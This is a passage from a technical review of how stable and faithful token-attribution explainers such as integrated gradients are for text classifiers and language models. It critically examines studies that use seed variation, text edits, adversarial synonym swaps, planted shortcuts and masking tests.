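I would therefore not count a low Jaccard between seeds against an explainer without further evidence. One test is to delete the top tokens of each list and run both models on the resulting texts. If deleting $a$ lowers the first model's output much more than the second's, the lists reflect a real difference between the models. If both models respond alike, the explainer has produced different lists for models that don't differ in this way. Zafar and colleagues tested each list only on the classifier it came from, so their results don't distinguish the two cases.

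The experiments are better evidence about what people can conclude from one model. A bank that explains why its current model rejected an application needs a list that is true of that model, whatever another seed would have produced. But suppose a researcher trains one classifier on film reviews and concludes from its lists that certain words make a review positive. This claim is about the task, so it should also hold for a second classifier that does the task equally well. If a new seed replaces a quarter of each list, one classifier isn't enough to support the claim.

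The same applies to claims about a type of model. Singh and Chaudhary's lists of tokens that suggest "Evaluation" describe two released Phi-3 models, and anyone who downloads those models can check the lists. They don't show whether a second training run of Phi-3 would respond to the same tokens.

### Which randomness matters

Training involves several kinds of randomness, and a training seed usually controls all of them. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each kind, varying only that one, and another 100 varying all three. They used three tabular and two image datasets, but no text.

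They kept only the networks whose accuracy was close to the best, with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For each pair of these, they compared the top 5% to 25% of input features on examples that both networks labeled the same way. On the tabular data, overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights differed, and it was also low when everything varied at once. A different order of examples or different dropout changed the lists less. The pattern was similar for the plain gradient, IG and two other explainers. On images, the effects of the three kinds of randomness differed much less.

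The networks also disagreed on labels more than you would expect from their accuracy. For up to about half of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at least two of the near-best networks predicted different classes. This measure counts an image even if only one network out of 100 differs from the rest. So even a crude comparison of labels can show that equally accurate models are different functions.

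If initial weights are also the main cause of disagreement for text, fine-tuned language models should agree more than separately pretrained ones, because fine-tuning usually starts from the same downloaded weights and only the head starts at random. None of the experiments above tests this directly. For larger language models, Apicella and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bogaert and others, who found substantially different explanations from models with similar performance, but those models differed in their training settings as well as their seeds.

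Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how often each feature makes the top k across several models. If half the seeds favour $a$ and half favour $b$, a reader would see that each comes first in 50% of the models, which is more useful than a single list with $a$ at the top.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), argues that no ranking can solve this problem. The paper considers a set of models and defines three properties of a ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model in the set, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties.

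The theorem assumes that, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, the set contains one model where $j$ has the larger attribution and another where $k$ does. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the model where $k$ has the larger attribution, so it is not faithful to that model. If the ranking puts $k$ first, the same argument applies to the other model.

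Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and there is no reason to doubt it. But the theorem adds little to its assumption, because if two models disagree about an order, no single order can match both. The more interesting question is how often models disagree in this way.

Their answer is that such models exist whenever features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data statistically unchanged and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Every model that favours $j$ then has an equally likely mirror image that favours $k$, so either order is equally likely. The words $a$ and $b$ meet this condition, but most pairs of words in a review don't. "Dreadful" and "film" may often occur together, yet a sentiment classifier has good reason to rely on "dreadful" whatever the seed.

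Their own results on tabular data show that correlation between two features isn't enough to make their order unstable. In a dataset of tumour measurements, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between seeds. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, they found three correlated pairs, none of them unstable.

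For features that aren't exactly interchangeable, they approximate the chance that one trained model has the wrong order by $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$. This is the earlier formula for sampled explainers with a sample of one, except that $\Delta$ is now the average gap over many training seeds and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. In the film example, if $\sigma$ is 0.1, "Plot" and "I", with an average gap of 0.02, would be in the wrong order for 42% of seeds, and "but" and "it", with an average gap of 0.25, for 0.6%. Running the explainer for longer on one model doesn't reduce this $\sigma$, because the variation is between models.

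The theorem also concerns a feature's average importance over many inputs, while a top-k list describes one text. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single inputs are at least as unstable on average. Their argument assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged, but the gap in a particular review can be much larger or smaller than the average.

They recommend giving up completeness by averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. If both models were equally likely, the average scores for $a$ and $b$ would each approach 0.5. These averages are a fair summary of what training tends to produce, but they describe neither $F_1$ nor $F_2$, so they can't explain the output of the one model a company has deployed.

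Averaging may also require more models than this suggests. For the two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the order changed in 45% of comparisons when each average used 10 models and in 30% when it used 25. It never changed with 50, but Caraker and colleagues had only 50 models. If they drew the models for each average without repeats, every average of 50 used the same models, so the order could not have changed.

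Their one experiment on a transformer is small. They fine-tuned DistilBERT to classify film-review sentences with five seeds, took ten sentences, and scored each token by the average attention it received across the network. They called a pair of adjacent tokens unstable if its order changed more than 10% of the time, so with five models, one disagreement was enough. They found that 14.5% of the pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad". The share was the same after one and three passes through the training data.

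Adding random noise to the attention weights instead made 88% of pairs unstable, but the noise was much larger than the changes made by fine-tuning. (The noise experiment used 59 pairs. The fine-tuning experiment must have counted a different number, because 14.5% of 59 is not a whole number.) After fine-tuning for one pass, the full rankings were very similar, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.956.

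Caraker and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say that it doesn't extend the theorem to transformers. Attention is also a poor substitute for an attribution score, since it isn't tied to any target and can't show whether a token counted for "positive" or "negative". The 14.5% isn't the share of top-k lists that would change, because two neighbouring tokens can swap places far below the cut. Computing IG on the same five models and comparing their top-5 lists would have been a more direct test, and would have needed little compute for a model of this size.

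## Small changes to the input text

All the comparisons so far kept the text fixed. But a user who corrects a typo or writes "movie" instead of "film" doesn't expect the reason for a label to change. Researchers therefore also test explainers by editing the text:

1. Edit the text without changing its meaning.
2. Run the model on both versions and keep the pair only if the answer is the same.
3. Compute the scores for both versions with the same explainer.
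4. Match each word of the original with its counterpart in the edited text.
5. Compare the two top-k lists.

Step 2 is necessary because a model's answer can change even when the meaning of the text doesn't. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of text edits, includes pairs of questions that a Llama model judged equivalent, but the model under test got one right and the other wrong. Rewording also gives the model a different sequence of tokens, which is why *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) tests five language models on reworded prompts.

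Edits to a prompt should stay within the part a user would write. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adds typos to the question but leaves the system prompt and answer-format markers alone. A typo in those parts might break the task itself.

### Matching the words of two texts

In "The plot was thin but I loved it", the top three words by absolute score are "loved", "thin" and "but", in positions 7, 4 and 5. Suppose an explainer lists the same three words after every edit, or "adored" if that replaces "loved". The overlap then depends entirely on how the analyst matches the words:

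| Edited text | Overlap by position | Overlap by spelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plot was thin but I loved it | 0.33 | 1 |
| I loved it but the plot was thin | 0.33 | 1 |
| The plot was thin but I adored it | 1 | 0.67 |

Deleting "The" moves every later word one place to the left, so comparing positions gives an overlap of only 0.33. Even that overlap is spurious, because position 4 holds "thin" in one text and "but" in the other. Comparing spellings fixes this, but it counts a synonym as a different word and doesn't distinguish between two occurrences of "the".

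A typo can also change how a word is split into tokens. A tokenizer may keep "loved" whole but split "lovd" into two pieces. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore merges the pieces of each word before comparing explanations. For each word, it keeps the piece score with the largest absolute value, including its sign, because averaging can dilute a strong score.

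A program that makes the edits can avoid most of these problems by recording where each word came from. A full paraphrase needs a separate tool to align the words, and some words will have no counterpart. If the edit deletes a listed word, the overlap can't reach 1 however stable the explainer is. One remedy is to rank only the words that appear in both texts and report separately how many listed words the edit removed.

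### Random edits to classifier inputs

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two small encoder classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, with four language models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The study took 200 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), AG News and IMDB (whole film reviews). It applied six kinds of edit to each text, each at three strengths, for a total of 64,800 cases across the six models.

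The edits were swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. Except for translation, each edit's strength was the share of characters or words to change, set at 5%, 10% or 20%.

They scored words by leave-one-out, with the probability of the predicted label as the target. For the language models, they put each text into a fixed prompt and read the label probabilities from the next-token prediction. The main measure was the top-1 flip rate:

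| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Mean | Mean, same label | Top-5 Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
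| Llama 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The flip rate averages 0.470 for the two encoders and 0.125 for the four language models, which is 73% lower. Counting only cases where the label stayed the same barely changes the encoders' rates and slightly lowers the language models'. The top-5 lists differ less than the flip rates suggest. A Jaccard similarity of 0.61 means about 3.8 of the five words are shared, and 0.85 to 0.89 means 4.6 or 4.7 are.

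Most of the gap comes from edits that damage the text:

| Edit | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms, back-translation | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

For the two character edits, the language models' flip rates were 72% to 74% lower than the encoders'. But the strongest of these edits are not small, since deleting one character in five damages about two-thirds of five-letter words. This test requires edits that preserve meaning, and the two designed to do that rarely changed the top word in either group.

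But those two low rates are hard to explain. Zhang and colleagues don't state a rule for matching words. If they compared spellings, replacing the top word with a synonym would count as a flip. The program was set to replace about 12% of words on average, so a flip rate of 3% seems too low. Their formula compares positions, which avoids this problem, but then back-translation should cause many flips by changing the number and order of words. Perhaps many of the edits changed little. The number of edited words is rounded down, so a text of fewer than 20 words doesn't change at the 5% setting.

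Comparing positions would also inflate the flip rate when words are deleted. If a program deletes two random words from a 20-word text, a top word that is equally likely to be at any position keeps its position only 30% of the time. An explainer that always chose the same word would then have a flip rate of 70%.

The language models' rate of 0.198 is far below that, so either the code matches words in some better way, or these models' top words were often near the start of the text. Ties could explain why the top words were near the start. A language model may give a label such high confidence that deleting any single word makes no measurable difference. All the words then tie at zero, and Zhang and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word. Under that rule, the first word would rank highest both times, and the explanation would look stable even though the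 scores didn't single out any word. Reporting how often the top score was tied would show whether this happened, which can't be determined by checking that the label stayed the same.

The encoders' results also need more explanation. RoBERTa kept its label in 100.0% of cases on all three datasets, despite edits that deleted a fifth of the characters or words. A classifier with an untrained head could produce this result, because it might give every text the same label. Its attribution scores would also be so small that their order was mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues don't report the classifiers' accuracy, which would show whether this happened.

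Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that one architecture gives more stable explanations than another, because the smallest language model is more than 50 times the size of either encoder and only the language models received a prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate architecture from size. The drop from 0.150 for Llama 8B to 0.083 for Llama 70B is better evidence of an effect of size, although larger models may also produce more ties.

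The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. For Qwen 7B on IMDB, the interval of 0.156 to 0.180 is what 3,600 independent cases would give, but the cases are 18 edits to each of 200 reviews.

All the authors work for Workday, which sells software for human resources and finance. They recommend the larger language models for audits. They say auditors of Workday's own application flagged the encoders' explanations because correcting a typo changed the stated reason, but they give no data on those audits.

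### Edits to prompts for generative models

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, tested free-form answers instead of labels. gSMILE works like LIME, but its target is how much the answer's meaning changes when the prompt changes.

In one experiment on three models, a single token was appended to each of ten prompts per model, and the sets of important tokens before and after were compared. The mean Jaccard similarity was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets were the same size, they shared about 76%, 62% and 61% of their tokens, respectively.

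Run-to-run noise may partly explain why these values look low for such a small edit. When Dehghani and colleagues ran gSMILE ten times on the unchanged prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the standard deviation of the scores was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.066 for Llama and 0.033 for Claude. The two models with noisier scores also had the lower Jaccard values. Comparing two runs on the same prompt would show what Jaccard value to expect from noise alone. Only a drop below that value would be evidence that the explainer is unstable under edits.

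Ten prompts per model are too few to rank the models, which are all old by 2026 standards. The test also doesn't require the answer to stay the same after the edit.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) presents a method for identifying which turns of a conversation, and which passages, led a language model to give an unsafe response. It doesn't compare token lists, but it does test the effect of paraphrasing. When every user turn was paraphrased, the method's F1 score against labelled evidence fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for turns and from 91.4 to 88.0 for passages, so the larger units were less stable in this case.

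### Word swaps chosen to change the list

Random edits measure how stable an explanation is on average. An attacker looks for the worst case instead. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, define robustness by the largest change an attacker can cause:

$$r = 1 - \max_{\tilde s}\, d\bigl(A(\tilde s), A(s)\bigr)$$

$A(s)$ is the set of scores for text $s$, $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1, and $\tilde s$ ranges over the permitted edits that keep the predicted label. No program can try every edit, so an attack gives only an upper limit on $r$, since a better search might find a larger change.

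Attacks of this kind date mostly from 2021 and 2022 and target BERT-size classifiers. Sinha and colleagues search as follows:

1. Rank the words by leave-one-out.
2. Starting with the most important, try up to 50 near-synonyms for each word.
3. Discard any text that changes the label, the part of speech or, by an automatic measure, too much of the meaning.
4. Keep the text whose scores differ most from the original's, and go on to the next word.

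They applied this to IG on 500 sentences from SST-2. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation with the original scores, first for the texts that the attack chose and then for a random choice among the permitted texts:

| Words swapped | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT with adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10% | 0.65, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53, 0.64 | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.43, 0.52 |
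| 40–50% | 0.31, 0.47 | 0.42, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.36 |

With up to 10% of the words swapped, random choice alone accounts for more than half of the drop in correlation from 1. The attack also had less effect on which words ranked high. The top halves of the two rankings shared 75% to 77% of their words after the attack and 79% to 81% after a random choice. Unrelated rankings would share 50% on average.

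Ivankay and colleagues tested six architectures and only allowed replacing one word with another, since inserting or deleting a word would change the text's length and make the scores harder to compare. In one example, the correlation between the IG scores before and after the attack was −0.07, while the classifier's confidence only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. But one of the swaps changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton" in a news item, which alters what the item reports. Automatic synonym lists often group related words that have different meanings, so calling the changes "imperceptible" is too generous.

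A later attack by some of the same researchers addresses this. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) measures the change in the scores relative to how noticeable the edit is, and uses language models to find replacements that fit the context.

The kind of edit matters too, but its effect is easy to confuse with the effect of which words are edited. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda et al., 2022) attacked IG on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. Misspelling words changed the explanation substantially, without changing the label, for 86.0% of sentences, compared with 67.1% for synonyms, 39.5% for different inflections and 32.1% for deletions. However, the attacks misspelled the most important words and deleted the least important ones, so the percentages don't show that IG is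 more stable under deletions than under misspellings.

### Whether the explainer or the model has changed

An edit can change which words the model relies on, and then the list should change too, though most of these researchers treat a changed list as a fault in the explainer. Suppose the film example comes from a linear model whose target is 0 at the baseline. The original text scores 2.20, of which "loved" contributes 2.10. If "liked" replaces "loved" and contributes only 0.40, the target falls to 0.50. The label is still "positive", but the scores of "thin" (−0.90) and "but" (0.55) are now larger in magnitude than that of "liked", so an explainer that still ranked the verb first would be wrong.

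Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that swapping synonyms can change which words a trained network uses without changing its label. They built a sentiment classifier in which one part selects about 20% of the words and a second part sees only those, so they knew which words were available for the decision. They then searched for synonym swaps that changed the selection but kept the label. With 10% of the words swapped, 31.8% of the edited texts had no selected word in common with the original, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% swapped, the share was 50.5%.

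No attribution method was used, so one can't have caused the changes. But the percentages come from a worst-case search on an unusual model, so they don't show how often ordinary edits have this effect.

A small experiment on a language model similarly suggests that the same answer can come from different internal computations. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on counting repeated tokens, with the instruction worded in five ways. Two of the wordings produced the correct answer, 10, but at one late layer the model's internal state pointed to 10 for one wording and to 8 for the other.

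Zhang and colleagues used leave-one-out, which measures the effect of deletions directly, and ran the models without random sampling wherever possible. If they matched the words correctly, a new top word means that the model now responds differently to deletions, not that the explainer made an error. The response may have changed only slightly, since the redundant words in a long review have nearly equal leave-one-out scores. Such near-ties could explain why the encoders' flip rates were highest on IMDB.

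An easy first check is to compare the target before and after the edit. In one example from Sinha and colleagues, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stayed negative, but the confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so the edit had plainly affected the model. A steady target is weaker evidence that the edit had no effect, since one word can lose influence as another gains it.

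Ju and colleagues suggest using models trained to resist attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions. The evidence for either remedy is weak. In the table above, the adversarially trained BERT had the lowest correlations, and RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four swaps while its IG ranking changed.

The deletion test suggested earlier for two training seeds is more direct, and it also works for two texts. If deleting "loved" has much the same effect in both texts but IG lists it for only one, the difference in the lists probably comes from IG. Redundant words need to be deleted together, because deleting only one may not show its effect. Repeating the explanation of the unedited text with another seed or more steps shows how much the list varies without any edit.

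The two-part classifier provides another control, though Ju and colleagues didn't use it to test explainers. If an edit leaves the selected words unchanged but an explainer now lists words outside the selection, the explainer is wrong, because the second part receives only the selected words.

An explainer can be stable because its output does not depend on the model. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) therefore uses edits that change the model's predicted label and checks whether the explanation changes too. An explainer that returns the same list before and after such an edit is probably missing whatever changed the prediction.

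## Whether the listed tokens are the ones the model relies on

An explainer that always lists the longest words in a text is perfectly stable, but it never runs the model. For "The plot was thin but I loved it", it lists "loved", "plot" and "thin". Two of these are also in IG's top three, so even a list that looks sensible may not be evidence of what the model did.

A list is faithful if it contains the tokens the model relied on. Faithfulness is harder to measure than stability because nobody usually knows which tokens those are. People can highlight the words that seem important to them, but the model may use others. Across three models, *ICE* (2026), which tests explanations by altering the input, found zero correlation between its faithfulness score and agreement with human highlights. Two more informative tests are to train a model so that the tokens it relies on are known, or to remove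 the listed tokens and see how the output changes.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues add tokens to the training data that decide the label, so they know what a good list should contain. Their procedure is:

1. Choose a rule, for example that a new token "#1" means "positive" and "#0" means "negative".
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the new tokens at random positions, and set the labels by the rule. Add these texts to the original data, which makes it 20% larger. Also build a test set in which every text follows the rule.
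3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data.
4. Run both on the new test set. The first model should get nearly everything right, which shows that it learned the rule. The second should do no better than chance, which shows that nothing else in the texts gives the label away.
5. Rank the tokens with each explainer and compare the top k with the planted ones.

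They did this for BERT and an LSTM on two collections of film reviews and one of toxic comments. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% in step 4, and the others scored 50%.

The labels followed one of three rules. In the simplest, a single token decides the label. In the second, "#0" or "#1" counts only if another special token is also in the text. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. For the last two rules, single special tokens were also inserted into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

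Precision at k is the share of the planted tokens that the explainer puts in its top k, where k is the number of planted tokens:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \bigl|\,\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}(x)\,\bigr|$$

$D$ is the test set. With one planted token, precision is the share of texts in which that token ranks first by attribution. The table gives averages over the three datasets. BERT and LSTMs are small and old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

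| Model | Explainer | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Gradient norm (L1 or L2) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | IG, zero baseline, logit or probability | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT | IG, mask baseline, logit | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | IG, mask baseline, probability, 100 steps | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| BERT | IG, mask baseline, probability, 1,000 steps | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
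| LSTM | Gradient norm (L2) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | IG, zero baseline, logit | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LSTM | IG, zero baseline, probability | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Where the table doesn't mention steps, precision was the same or nearly the same with 100 and 1,000 steps. IG with a zero baseline had therefore converged, yet it ranked the one deciding token first in only 29% of short film reviews. That is much better than chance, about 5% for a 20-token text, but a reader who sees one list can't tell whether its top token is the deciding one.

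On BERT with the logit as the target, the mask baseline beat the zero baseline in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule and tied in the other two. It also beat padding in eight of nine, which agrees with Enguehard's results. But with the probability as the target, the mask baseline was worse than zero in six of nine when IG used 100 steps. The target matters because the gradient of a probability $p$ is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$. At a single point this factor is the same for every token, so it can't change how plain gradients rank the tokens. But IG adds up gradients from many points, and the factor gives more weight to points where $p$ is near 0.5.

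With a zero baseline on BERT, IG had the same precision to two decimals as gradient times input in all nine combinations. Perhaps this is because BERT rescales each token's vector before the first attention layer, which may undo most of the shrinking along the path to zero. The two methods differed on the LSTM, which has no such step. For the token-in-context rule on long reviews, IG scored 0.67 and gradient times input scored 0.35.

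The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually found only one of two planted tokens, while IG did much better. So a method that passes the test on one architecture may fail on another. Bastings and colleagues also trained only one model per setting and ran each test once. Their planted tokens completely determine the label, whereas a real classifier may combine many weak clues. Passing the test therefore shows that an explainer can find a strong shortcut, but not that it ranks ordinary words correctly.

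### Removing the listed tokens

Planted tests need a model trained for the purpose, but a masking test works on any model. It removes the top-ranked tokens, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Comprehensiveness, which Enguehard used to compare baselines, does this for one list length. Sufficiency keeps only the listed tokens and checks whether the output stays about the same.

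The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) combines several list lengths into one number. Liu and colleagues use it to test their Jacobian Scopes. They remove the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens, record the change in the log-probability of the correct next token each time, and compute the area between the resulting curve and zero:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,(k_{i+1} - k_i)\,\bigl(\Delta \log p_{k_i} + \Delta \log p_{k_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

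If the log-probability changes by −2, −3 and −4, the area is ½ × 0.05 × (−5) + ½ × 0.10 × (−7) = −0.475. A more negative score means the removed tokens supported the output more strongly.

This score can penalize a correct list. In the film example, suppose the model is linear, so that removing a token lowers the target by exactly its attribution score. Removing the top three tokens by absolute value ("loved", "thin" and "but") lowers the target by only 1.75, because removing "thin" raises it. Removing the top three by signed value ("loved", "but" and "it") lowers it by 2.95. The signed list therefore scores better, even though "thin" has three times as large an effect as "it". Redundant words cause a different error, as they do for leave-one-out.

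The test also favours explainers that resemble it. An explainer that scores each token by removing it will do well when the test removes tokens too. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show which perturbation is right.

### Masked text is unlike the training data

Masking tests face the same objection that Madsen and colleagues raise against baselines. If removing tokens makes the prediction collapse, those tokens may have been important, or the model may be handling unfamiliar input poorly.

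Liu and colleagues checked this by repeating their whole zero-masking test with padding tokens, which keep the text the same length. They tested models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) and of a translation (IWSLT). The table gives the AOPC with zeros, then with padding. Fisher Scope is their method for finding the tokens that most affect the whole predicted distribution.

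| Ranking | Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 4B, IWSLT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | −0.23, −0.34 | −0.42, −0.63 | −0.18, −0.14 |
| IG | −0.69, −0.77 | −0.69, −0.81 | −1.34, −0.42 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12, −1.32 | −1.56, −0.80 | −1.17, −0.43 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17, −1.37 | −1.67, −0.80 | −1.20, −0.46 |

When masking used padding instead of zeros, the Scopes kept their ranking relative to the older methods on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma 3 1B, the large differences between methods almost disappeared, so that model's zero-masking result depended on the use of zeros. On Gemma 3 4B, IG was the best method for translation with zeros but no better than the others with padding. One of the Scopes is best or tied for best in all 12 settings, and Liu and colleagues say that their main conclusion therefore holds. But on Gemma 3 1B the leads are about 0.01, no larger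 than the standard error.

A more thorough answer is to replace the listed tokens with words that make a fluent sentence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test then runs as follows:

1. Blank out the top 10% of tokens.
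2. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the label the first model considered second most likely.
3. If the first model's label changes, stop. Otherwise, blank out another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

An explainer does well if the editor needs to change few tokens.

To test whether the edited texts were natural, the researchers measured how improbable 200 original film-review sentences were under the first model, Gemma 2B. They counted an altered text as unnatural if it was more improbable than 99% of these sentences. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, 93% to 99% of texts with mask tokens were unnatural by this standard, compared with 20% to 81% of texts with tokens erased, depending on the explainer, and 1% to 11% of texts altered by the editors. For a version fine-tuned on the task, hardly any texts were unnatural with any of the methods. The objection to masking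 is therefore much stronger for general-purpose models than for the fine-tuned classifiers in older experiments.

The table gives the average percentage of tokens blanked out with one of the editors, so lower is better:

| Ranking | Fine-tuned: SST-2, IMDB, AG News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2, IMDB, AG News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5, 29.1, 42.9 | 41.4, 42.1, 46.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5, 32.7, 42.0 | 40.8, 43.1, 45.0 |
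| IG | 45.7, 43.3, 43.8 | 44.7, 43.4, 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6, 43.8, 44.0 | 44.8, 45.4, 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm did well on film reviews and IG was no better than random, as one might expect from the planted tests on BERT. On the instruction-tuned model, all the methods were close to random, and on news articles none beat random consistently across the three editors.

Fluent replacements can flip the label by adding a new meaning. If the editor changes "a very good film" to "a barely good film", the label may flip even though deleting "very" would have made no difference. The explainer then gets credit for finding a convenient place to insert that meaning.

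### Conflicting results on recent language models

Some researchers avoid a fixed cutoff by masking at random, keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this soft masking favors methods whose scores are high on average, because they keep more of the text and so change the output less. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients (IG) kept 18. Random scores beat IG on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089.

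Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of the tokens on average. With $\alpha = ½$, they become 0.9 and 0.3, which keep 60%, and their order stays the same.

Huang and Chan applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on three classification tasks and two writing tasks. IG beat random scores on sufficiency for all three models. On comprehensiveness, it beat random scores on one of the two smaller models, tied with them on the other, and scored 0.366 against 0.377 for random on the 70B model. Their method had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

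A more worrying result for short lists is that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half the text, and a top-5 list usually covers far less. Huang and Chan can't say whether the highest-ranked tokens are in the wrong order or the model needs more context to do the task.

In their ordinary masking test, removing tokens from reviews in IG's order changed Llama 8B's label slightly less readily than removing them in a random order. But when they started from an empty text and added tokens, the original label returned sooner with IG's order than with a random one. This would happen if IG had found real evidence but the reviewers had stated their verdict several times. A few of the listed words would then be enough to restore the label, while removing them would leave other words that express the same verdict.

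Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, report a more favourable result for IG. They tested six decoder models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks, and IG beat random scores in all 18 combinations. They used the uncorrected soft masking, but its flaw helped random scores in Huang and Chan's test, so it doesn't easily explain IG's better result here. A better explanation may be that *Noiser* adds sufficiency and comprehensiveness together, which can hide a weak result on one of them. On short biographies, a task both teams used, Huang and Chan found that IG beat random scores on sufficiency for all three models but on comprehensiveness for only one.

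*Noiser* also gives the top half of the words to a larger model and checks whether that model can guess the output. A correct guess shows that the words are informative, but not that the first model used them. For example, anyone who knows basketball can complete "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" from the name alone, whether or not the first model relied on the name.

Joshi and colleagues found that masking IG's top tokens with whitespace caused large drops in accuracy on a hate-speech dataset. This supports IG's choice of words, but they criticize IG for concentrating on a few toxic words and missing others that matter in context. They base the claim about missing words partly on how well IG's words agree with a reference list rather than on the model's behaviour.

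Evidence on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt, also conflicts. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* uses prompts in which one example supplies the information needed for the answer, and checks whether an attribution method ranks that example highest. A simple method worked best, and gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models. However, Datta, Wang and colleagues, in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, conclude that IG reliably captures the influence of individual examples and that later examples usually score higher.

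Both could be right, because an example can influence the output by coming last in the prompt, even if another contains the crucial information. IG would then be faithful to the model but miss the example a careful reader would use. In that case, a test based on the crucial example measures both the model's reasoning and the explainer.

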